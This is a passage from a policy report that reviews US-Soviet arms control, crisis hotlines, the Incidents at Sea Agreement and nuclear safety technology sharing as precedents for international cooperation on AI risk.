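Some of the imprecision caused trouble later. Kissinger and Dobrynin had not settled whether the freeze would cover submarine missiles, the area where Soviet construction was fastest. The Chiefs thought a freeze without them was unacceptable, and the two governments spent another year on the question. In July 1972 Kissinger and Dobrynin signed an undisclosed "clarification" that defined a modern submarine missile by the kind of submarine that carried it. Read literally, the definition could have allowed the Soviet Union unlimited missiles on diesel submarines. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, learned of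 it about a year later. The Chiefs pressed for a new definition and negotiators closed the gap in 1974, although Kissinger maintained that the original wording had been an American achievement. The officers and diplomats who had spent years on such definitions might have caught the problem earlier.

In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits the private talks with the approach to SALT, an agreement on Berlin and the 1972 summit. He can fairly say in defence of those talks that the delegations had been stuck for more than a year.

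The back channel complicates the case for working through the military. Kissinger belonged to the national security staff, so on the American side it was a security channel of a kind, but it worked partly because it excluded the uniformed military and nearly everyone else.

### Getting the Chiefs to agree

Nixon still needed the Chiefs' support. He was in Moscow for the summit in May 1972 when they objected to a Soviet demand to keep some older missile submarines outside the agreed limits. Kissinger's deputy, General Alexander Haig, telephoned Moorer from the White House to report the president's distress. The Chiefs said they would "acquiesce" if Nixon could get nothing better. Haig asked for stronger wording. In a conference call they considered "concur", "endorse", "consent" and "accept", and settled on "in accord". Nixon signed the next day.

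The agreements fell well short of what the Chiefs had asked for. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Moorer had told the defence secretary in mid-1971 that each side should have up to four ABM sites. The treaty allowed two, one at the capital and one at a missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. The Chiefs had later pressed for equal totals of offensive weapons, but the freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618. It also capped submarine missiles at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

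Moorer argued that the American lead in bombers and MIRVs would make up the difference, provided the government sped up work on the new Trident submarine. A week after the summit, the Chiefs asked for three assurances: better intelligence to check Soviet compliance, an aggressive modernisation programme, and vigorous research. These closely resembled the safeguards their predecessors had obtained for the test ban. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

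### What happened to Allison

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with great influence over military spending, was unhappy with the result. He had cast the deciding vote for the American ABM programme, and the treaty had just cut it to almost nothing. At the hearings he asked Allison to confirm a calculation that a Soviet first strike would destroy 96 percent of the Minuteman force. Allison replied that he knew of no credible study that produced such a figure. He promised Jackson his own analysis, but could not get the Pentagon to release it.

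Jackson decided that Allison had become "one of those disarmers" and had him removed from the delegation. Allison retired in 1973, and Jackson chose General Edward Rowny of the Army to replace him. In an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny says he learned that Kissinger had given Jackson the right to name him as part of a deal for Jackson's support of the ABM Treaty. Allison recalled that the Chiefs had wanted an admiral but that Moorer gave way. The post also lost status, because SALT I had five principal delegates and the new delegation had one, with the rest as advisers.

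Although Allison had opposed limits on MIRVs and a complete ban on missile defences, his career suffered because he would not disown an agreement that his superiors had endorsed. An officer asked to negotiate with a rival today could conclude that doing so might damage their career, even if their superiors approve the result.

Rowny represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff for six years and was the only American to stay on the SALT II team throughout. Rearden and Foulks write in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1977-1980* that President Carter's eagerness for a treaty worried the Chiefs because he had not firmly committed to any offsetting improvements in American weapons.

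Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The Joint Chiefs told the Senate that it was a modest but useful step, and tied their support to new weapons programmes. Rowny, the Chiefs' own negotiator, thought the treaty favoured the Soviet Union, particularly in the largest missiles, and resigned so that he could oppose it. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so nobody can say whether the Chiefs' support would have been enough for ratification.

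### Akhromeyev and the SS-23

By the mid-1980s the Soviet military was sometimes proposing limits itself. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons, starting with intermediate-range missiles in Europe and half of each side's strategic forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had drawn up the plan with a small group in the General Staff. If the General Staff expected Washington to refuse, it risked little by proposing the plan, but the first stage closely resembled the treaties that followed.

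Akhromeyev went with Gorbachev to the Reykjavik summit that October and led the Soviet experts in an all-night session opposite Nitze. The Americans wanted both countries to reduce to the same level, while the Soviets wanted to cut each existing force by half, which would have preserved inequalities. At about two in the morning Akhromeyev left the room, apparently to consult Gorbachev, and returned about an hour later ready to accept equal ceilings. The two teams agreed on 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, the numbers that went into START I five years later. The summit itself broke down over President Reagan's plans for missile defence.

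Akhromeyev could make that concession because he knew the forces and had the standing to defend it to other officers, but he still needed Gorbachev's permission.

Gorbachev did not always consult Akhromeyev. The Soviet army had recently begun deploying a mobile missile, the SS-23, whose range it gave as 400 km, too short for the INF Treaty to cover. American officials thought the missile could fly farther and wanted it included. Gorbachev agreed to this when Secretary of State George Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987. Soviet officers objected strongly to losing a new weapon that they believed was outside the treaty's terms, and Akhromeyev, who supported the treaty, resented the concession. The Soviet Union still destroyed more than 200 of the missiles.

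### Leaders, officers and scientists

Historians and political scientists disagree about who was responsible for these agreements. The simplest explanation is that political leaders wanted them. This fits the timing of SALT I well, since Nixon needed a summit and Brezhnev wanted recognition as an equal. It also fits Gorbachev's decision to give up the SS-23 over his officers' objections. But SALT II never came into force, even though both leaders backed it. Leaders could start an agreement, and in Moscow they could probably impose one, but an American president also had to get it through the Senate.

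A second view is that officers accepted limits that spared their own programmes. MIRVs are the best evidence. The 1972 freeze is also good evidence, because the United States was not building new missile launchers. Smith told Kissinger that the freeze would restrain Soviet programmes but not American ones, and that getting it would be "quite a trick". The ABM Treaty fits less well, since the Chiefs lost most of a system they had wanted, and the SS-23 does not fit at all.

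Officers were also less uniformly hostile to limits than this view suggests. Allison said the Chiefs came to believe that ever more long-range nuclear weapons would take money from conventional forces. CNA (2024) finds a related motive in Russian military writing, which treats arms control as a way to make planning more predictable and to restrain an arms race.

The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista emphasise the role of scientists and other experts. In Adler's account (1992), a community of American strategists and scientists developed the idea that missile defences could make an arms race worse, which then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between scientists. Evangelista (1999) adds that the Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but those who reached the top leader could change it quickly.

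The ABM Treaty is the strongest case for those who credit scientists with persuading Soviet leaders. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, suggested over lunch with a Soviet official that both countries give up large missile defences. The Soviet view then was that defence was moral and offence was not. According to an account published by the PIR Center (2024), the American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders. That does not show that scientists carried it there, because Foster was a government official talking to another official. A RAND essay weakens the case further, finding that civilian defence analysts in the Soviet Union made little headway for most of two decades because the defence ministry and General Staff kept military policy to themselves. Evangelista could reply that influential scientists went straight to the leadership, which is plausible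 for Gorbachev's years but harder to show for 1972.

Scientists probably helped persuade both governments that limits on missile defences were desirable. Their influence explains much less about the exact terms, which reflect the officers' preferences more clearly. None of these cases shows a military bringing about an agreement that its political leaders did not already want. The General Staff wrote even its abolition plan for a general secretary who was looking for one. This counts against the hope that today's officers could take up AI risk with a rival while their governments remain indifferent to it.

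### What the officers added

Officers knew things that the diplomats did not, and could say whether a proposed limit would work. Some Americans wanted to restrict the weight that Soviet missiles could lift, but Allison pointed out that a better propellant would increase it without any change that an outsider could see. Such expertise could also be a reason to refuse limits, as it was with MIRVs. The United States shared more information than the Soviet Union at first. TIME's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reported from Helsinki that Smith had described the American force in detail, including its 1,054 land-based missiles, and that his candour probably surprised the Soviet delegation. The Soviet Union did not officially supply its own totals until SALT II.

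The officers' approval also mattered in Congress and the press. Before the 1972 summit, Kissinger told sceptical members of Congress that the Chiefs had insisted on a missile defence site at Washington, without mentioning that they had wanted three sites. Garrity and Mahan show that he counted on Moorer to help win over conservative columnists.

Compliance was the part of the treaties that depended most on the military. SALT I created a Standing Consultative Commission in which the two sides could raise suspected violations. Its minutes for June 1974, in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), list a brigadier general and several other officers among those present. The INF Treaty went much further, with inspectors visiting missile bases and factories. The Pentagon set up an On-Site Inspection Agency for this and put an Army general in charge. According to the US Air Force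 Institute for National Security Studies, the Air Force staff division that had devised the service's positions on arms control later carried out many of its treaty duties.

These skills fade without use. In 2024, before New START expired, CNA warned that Russia could soon have a generation of officers who had never negotiated or carried out an arms agreement. It also found no sign that Moscow still had an arms control process like the old commission and its working group.

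## Crisis hotlines and rules for forces that meet at sea

While officials argued over tests and missiles, Washington and Moscow also agreed on several confidence-building measures, which left both arsenals alone. People who want a hotline for AI usually have these agreements in mind. Four of them matter most:

| Agreement | Who communicates | What triggers a message | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
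| Hotline (1963) | heads of government | an emergency, as the sender judges it | delivers it promptly to the head of government |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | the two governments | a nuclear accident or unexplained incident, and some missile launches | no set duty |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | the two navies | a dangerous encounter, or a planned activity that could endanger others | looks into it and discusses it at a yearly meeting |
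| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | duty staff in both capitals | events listed in treaties, such as a missile test | passes it to the agencies concerned |

### The 1963 hotline

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a communications link between their leaders as part of a much larger disarmament plan, but the Soviet Union would not separate the link from the rest of its plan. The Cuban missile crisis that October showed how badly they needed one. In December the United States suggested setting up the link separately from the disarmament plans. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, who represented the two countries at the disarmament conference in Geneva, signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, less than two weeks before Khrushchev proposed the limited test ban.

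The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) and its annex lay down how a message travels:

1. The sender writes in their own language, so Moscow's messages arrive in Russian and Washington's in English.
2. Operators encode the text with a tape that the sender's government has prepared. That government has already handed a matching tape to the receiving country's embassy, which passes it on to the terminal at home.
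3. The message goes by cable through Helsinki, Stockholm, Copenhagen and London, or by radio through Tangier if the cable fails.
4. Operators at the other end decode it and get it promptly to their head of government.

The tapes kept the message secret and helped authenticate it, since only someone with the right tape could produce text that decoded properly. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to reply. It also doesn't list the occasions for using the link, because the Americans thought it unwise to specify them all in advance.

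The American terminal of the Washington–Moscow hotline was in the Pentagon, so military staff ran the link, but they had no authority to start a conversation on it. Diplomats had negotiated the link, and political leaders decided what to say on it. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. The two countries used it again in the 1973 war, and in 1984 they agreed to add facsimile machines that could send maps and charts.

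Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. The test ban followed within weeks, although secret letters between the leaders probably did more than the hotline to bring it about.

### Reporting one's own accidents

Leaders could choose whether to use the hotline, but the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 required the two governments to notify each other of certain events. Each had to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to give notice of missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction.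 The governments would send urgent messages mainly by hotline.

A planned launch is easy to report because the other side will probably see it anyway. Accidents are harder to report because the state that has one must judge for itself whether it is serious enough to mention. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five missiles coming from the United States. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to escalate the alert. This looks like the kind of event the 1971 agreement was meant to cover, but the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. To report it, Moscow would have had to tell its main enemy that the Soviet warning system couldn't be trusted. A government whose own AI system had failed might keep quiet for the same reason.

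### Two navies negotiate

American and Soviet forces had been clashing since 1945, at first mostly in the air, where by one account the United States lost more than 200 airmen. During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew and sailed farther from home, and the clashes moved to the sea. Captains steered at each other's ships to see who would give way, and pilots flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the US carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012).

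The United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea in 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, after one of its destroyers collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in what the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) calls a "game of chicken".

Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think that fear of escalation was probably the main reason Moscow changed its mind. That year more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a single exercise, and in such crowded waters one collision might have drawn in other ships before anyone in the capitals could intervene. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the negotiations that naval leaders worried about young commanders who lacked the maturity or skill to handle their ships near the Americans.

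The Soviet Union had also become more vulnerable to harassment. Its intelligence ships now patrolled off both American coasts, where they were as exposed as American intelligence ships were off Soviet coasts, and its navy could not protect its large merchant fleet everywhere.

Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion among naval officers, away from political attention. John Warner, a civilian official in the US Navy Department, led the American side and had become Secretary of the Navy by the time he signed the agreement with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov on 25 May 1972. They signed it at the same Moscow summit as SALT I, so the officers had the advantage of negotiating when both leaders wanted agreements to sign.

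The main rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, are these:

- Ships must avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations. Those that are spying must keep a safe distance and not embarrass or endanger the ship they are watching.
- Ships and aircraft may not simulate attacks on the other side. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over its ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
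- Ships manoeuvring close to each other must use recognised international signals.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement did not require either side to stop spying. Its rules for encounters set no minimum distance in metres, so captains still had to use their judgement. It also had no rules for how submerged submarines should behave towards each other, which kept the most secret part of both fleets out of the discussion.

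When an encounter went wrong, the navy with a complaint took it to the other's naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. The two navies then reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting, which they took turns hosting. Neither navy could impose a penalty, but each could make operations harder for the other's ships, which gave both a reason to settle complaints.

### The annual meetings

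Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American team at the first review, in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie*, by the naval historian David Winkler (2016), quotes Weinel's orders to his officers, which included "Take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets." Weinel also told them to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right.

The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people that Weinel was an honest man. The meeting led to a protocol that banned each side from simulating attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

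Later that year, the two countries sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits the agreement.

The meetings came under more strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States complained of six violations in eight days around one of its ships, the *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and two more followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, and one of his admirals recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day delay if he asked for it. A legal adviser objected that the Soviet Union might then claim that the Americans had broken the agreement. He added that the navy should use the review because it was the place to seek redress for violations.

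The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish outings. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says their hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The following year, the Americans took the visiting Soviet officers to a home and garden store in Virginia.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships tried to obstruct the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement and the Soviet navy stopped, according to the admiral who then commanded the Pacific Fleet. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet officers very conciliatory at the 1984 review. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several US delegations, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet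 services.

That attachment probably helped keep the meetings going when relations between the governments were poor. It also outlasted the Soviet Union. The two navies met in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records another meeting in Washington in July 2019.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

People usually quote a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes this figure from Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler also finds a substantial drop over the first decade.

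The figures don't show that the agreement caused the fall. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969 without any agreement, partly because the United States had complained. They rose again in 1970. A comparison that starts from a bad year will therefore exaggerate the improvement. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, which might have calmed captains on both sides even without the agreement.

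It is also unclear what counts as an incident. According to a Naval Historical Foundation review, Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. The book runs to 2016. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have passed that total by about 1980, so the two figures can hardly be counts of the same thing.

Better evidence comes from cases in which one navy complained about a specific practice and the other changed it. Lehman said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review, and that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. The obstruction after the airliner was shot down also ended when the US Navy protested. These accounts come from Americans who had reason to think well of the agreement, but they connect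 a complaint to a change in behaviour. Détente also can't explain what happened in 1983.

The agreement was less useful when a government wanted the confrontation. In February 1988 two American ships entered waters off Crimea claimed by the Soviet Union to assert a right of passage, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. The agreement covered only the high seas. The captains also understood each other's intentions, so better communication would not have settled the dispute over whether the American ships were allowed to be there.

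### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Warner, who had become a senator by the early 1980s, started a working group with Senator Sam Nunn. The group proposed centres in Washington and Moscow to keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Staff would also discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in touch if terrorists got hold of a bomb.

The centres that Secretary of State Shultz and his Soviet counterpart agreed to in September 1987 had a much narrower purpose. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that suggest the Soviets narrowed it. The American delegation had proposed several roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

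The centres opened in April 1988 and mostly exchange messages that other treaties require. For example, under an agreement from that year, a country planning to launch a long-range ballistic missile must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area. Staff send the details in an agreed format over a dedicated satellite link. The American centre immediately translates incoming messages and distributes them to the relevant agencies, and the two centres test the link every two hours. Because the governments have approved these exchanges in advance, the centres can communicate without waiting for a decision from senior officials.

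The Soviet Union put its centre in the defence ministry, while the United States put its own in the State Department. The State Department could therefore reach the Russian military on 11 September 2001, when American forces went on high alert and the Pentagon's own link was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, sent word through the centre that the alert was not directed at Russia.

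Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in January 1995. Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry of an upcoming research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre was inside the defence ministry, although nobody has established why the original notice didn't get there.

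The US centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. The United States and Russia eventually exchanged more than 25,000 under New START. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the American centre sent 1,182 New START messages and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty the next year but continued to give notice of missile launches. Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, and Zhukov concede that these totals do not prove the centres have made war less likely. They do show that routine messages can continue after political relations collapse. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) ranks launch notices among the most important remaining ways to reduce nuclear risk, now that the prospects for arms control are poor.

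### Why these channels worked

The danger was plain to both sides. A captain could see the other ship turning towards him, and the Soviet navy had lost a bomber and its crew. Both sides were also vulnerable in much the same way, because each had spy ships and aircraft that the other could harass. Warnings about a danger that only one side believes in would be much harder to sustain.

Few people had to agree, and those who did could give orders to the forces involved. If Gorshkov wanted his captains to stop shining searchlights at the bridges of American ships, he could order them to stop. Pedrozo argues against a similar agreement with China partly because fishing vessels and civilian agencies did much of the harassing, and a deal between navies would not bind them.

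The agreements also didn't require either side to reveal much that it wanted to hide. Each side could detect the other's missile tests, and two captains who had nearly collided already knew what had happened. Weinel's orders and the omission of submerged submarines kept secrets out of the talks. The duty to report nuclear accidents was the exception, and Petrov's false alarm suggests that it was hard to honour.

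Some military uses of AI meet these conditions fairly well. If a navy loses control of a drone boat near a rival's ships, the navy owns the boat and both sides can see it. In an article for the European Leadership Network, Gryazin suggests that states give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, much as the two navies did for their own dangerous activities.

Hotlines and naval rules are a much worse fit for a civilian frontier model. A company runs the model, so its government may be slow to learn that something has gone wrong, and a rival government may see nothing until the damage spreads. A useful warning might also have to describe what the model can do or the weakness it exploited. A navy complaining about a near collision could say whose ship was involved, but the source of an AI incident may be less clear. Gryazin also wants dedicated procedures for AI incidents, but he notes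 that AI can make it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack or manipulated information.

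## Sharing safety technology with a rival

A hotline lets one state warn another after something has gone wrong. A state can also try to prevent accidents by giving its rival better safety equipment. The usual example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code.

The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were little more than locks in a weapon's control and firing systems. A thief, or an officer who wanted to start a war without orders, could have the bomb and still be unable to set it off. Later PALs encrypt some of the information the weapon needs to fire, and some weapons will wreck themselves without a nuclear explosion if anyone tampers with them.

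On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy the locks for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered weapons for both American and allied forces.

The United States also had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. A Soviet commander who fired without orders would probably have been firing at America or its allies, and American leaders might not have known that the attack was unauthorized. A lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield or a missile's range, so helping the Soviet Union fit them seemed to carry little military risk.

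### What Washington told Moscow

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech to an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. In a public speech, rather than a negotiation, he could share the idea without asking for anything in return, and Soviet officials could adopt it without admitting that their own weapons lacked locks.

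It is less clear how much technical detail the Soviet Union received. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) states that the United States shared basic designs. A policy speech could explain what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but an engineer would still have had to design one.

It is also unclear whether American encouragement had any effect. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, but its leaders already distrusted their officers enough to keep many warheads in the custody of separate units, and they might well have developed locks anyway.

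### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and held back in others, even when it stood to gain from sharing. He compares the Soviet episode of the early 1960s with three later ones, involving Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century. He uses government records and interviews to trace how each attempt succeeded or failed.

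According to Ding, how a country can share safety technology with a rival depends on how complex the technology is. With a simple device, the rival mostly needs to know that it exists and why it is useful, and its own engineers can do the rest. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. A modern permissive action link (PAL), which prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, is part of the warhead's design, so an engineer who explains it may have to discuss parts of the weapon that both countries keep secret. Ding argues that rivals share such technology only when their experts have worked together long enough to pass on tacit knowledge and to trust each other with sensitive subjects.

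RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes cooperation with the Soviets to earlier contact between experts, and says that a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. But the American and Soviet weapons laboratories did not work together until 1988, about 25 years after McNaughton's speech, so Ding's explanation, that the early locks were simple, fits the Soviet case better. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar reason and add that Americans could explain the locks without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

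Four cases can't establish the theory, since they differed in many other ways. Russia in the 1990s, unlike China, was short of money and glad of American help. RAND reports that American officials also feared that if Pakistan's government had firmer control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness, raising the overall risk.

### Measuring each other's explosions

A problem left over from the test ban finally brought the two countries' weapons laboratories together. The treaty Nixon signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had not approved it because the two governments disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. In 1987 specialists from the laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The governments then agreed that each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while both sides measured it, as the Center for Nonproliferation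 Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes.

The Soviet Union wanted to rely on seismographs, which can sit thousands of miles from a test. American officials said that such readings could be wrong by as much as 100 percent. They preferred a system called CORRTEX, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* explains how it worked:

1. Technicians lowered a coaxial cable into a hole a few yards from the buried bomb.
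2. The explosion destroyed the cable from the bottom upwards.
3. Instruments measured how fast the cable grew shorter, which showed the speed of the shock wave.
4. Scientists put that speed into a formula to calculate the yield.

CORRTEX was more accurate, but it brought foreign technicians very close to a nuclear weapon. Moscow would consider it only if the measurements revealed nothing about how the bomb was made. Washington hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988).

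By August 1988, 45 Soviet staff were working in the Nevada desert under 105 pages of rules. Americans needed an invitation to go inside the orange plastic fence around the Soviet trailers, and signs beside the cables warned that guards could use deadly force. Each country gave the other data on five of its past explosions, including their yields. The Americans had never seen yield data from the Soviets before. The United States carried out its test explosion on 17 August, and the Soviet Union carried out the second in September at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

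In one embarrassing incident in July, Soviet inspectors searched the belongings of a US official and two American contractors who had been at Semipalatinsk, and found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock. American officials called it a misunderstanding, but the three did not get a second trip.

The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting the American physicists mattered more than the measurements. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the American laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts to keep weapons and nuclear materials secure. This is good evidence for Ding's emphasis on contact between experts, although Gorbachev and Reagan had to want the treaty before the scientists could meet.

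### The exchanges with China

Chinese weapons scientists approached Los Alamos soon after the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker recounts the exchanges that followed. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and pressed for the exchanges, so he has a stake in how people remember them.

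In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts let him take home rock samples, which Los Alamos analysed. They also asked for American help with PALs. Agnew relayed the request, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason was odd, because the treaty's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and the treaty counts China, which tested a bomb in 1964, as an existing one.

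Five scientists from the Chinese weapons programme visited Los Alamos in 1988, among them Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. The two countries' scientists were in contact before 1994, the year Ding gives for the first visit by senior Chinese officials. Americans went to Lop Nur again in 1990. The Chinese knew that only two of the five American visitors were full weapons scientists and that the other three had links to American intelligence.

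By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads were probably not "one-point safe", which gave them a safety reason for going further. In a one-point safe weapon, an accident that sets off the conventional explosive at any single point won't cause a significant nuclear explosion. China seemed to rely on careful handling instead. In October Hecker led a delegation to the weapons laboratories at Mianyang, in Sichuan. He did not know that China was testing a more advanced warhead design at Lop Nur that week.

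Hecker wanted the programme to begin with basic science, which he thought would build trust, and to include weapon safety. The State Department restricted it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the programme, and both governments brought in civilian laboratories. In June 1998 the programme held a useful demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and keeping track of nuclear material. By then, Hecker says, the Americans had lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

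In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads, relying partly on documents that a Chinese informant had given the CIA in 1995. That March the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel also warned against ending scientific contacts. The US government discouraged them anyway, and China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

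General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, later set a condition for resuming cooperation: a letter from the United States stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian would not drop the condition, because many people in China had believed the Cox report and now looked down on the country's bomb designers as copyists.

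Civilian cooperation recovered better and led to a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Rivalry has since stopped official work on nuclear security, but NTI, a Washington non-profit, helped run a meeting of American and Chinese experts at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

Hecker's history complicates Ding's explanation. Some of the scientists had known each other for years and were willing to discuss weapon safety, but the US government stopped them. Although expert contact may be necessary for sharing complex safety technology, it isn't enough.

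Hecker also gives critics of such exchanges a better argument than the Cox report did, which is that experts in close enough contact to share a safety method can also pass on the habits of a good weapons laboratory. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about specific American secrets than about how American laboratories did science, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons complex along American lines. Hu Side, who directed that complex in the 1990s, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 staff worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks. The rest mainly maintained the weapons, so Hu was more interested in basic science.

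### Which AI safety methods could a rival misuse?

A PAL controls who can use a weapon without making the weapon better. Many AI safety methods are part of how developers make a model useful in the first place. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask of each kind of research whether sharing it could advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone an opening for sabotage. RAND works through some of the same problems. Their examples, with two low-risk candidates added at the end, look like this:

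| Method | Use for safety | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly | makes the model more likely to do what people want | a more capable product, or one that follows party ideology |
| Tests for dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons design | show what the model could help someone do | material for training those skills, and possibly weapons secrets |
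| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | may provide evidence that the model is safe | ideas for more efficient models, useful to developers short of chips |
| Methods of verifying an AI agreement | show whether the other side is complying | probably little, if they protect the developer's secrets |
| Incident reporting and agreed danger thresholds | help people notice and respond to trouble | little technical knowledge |

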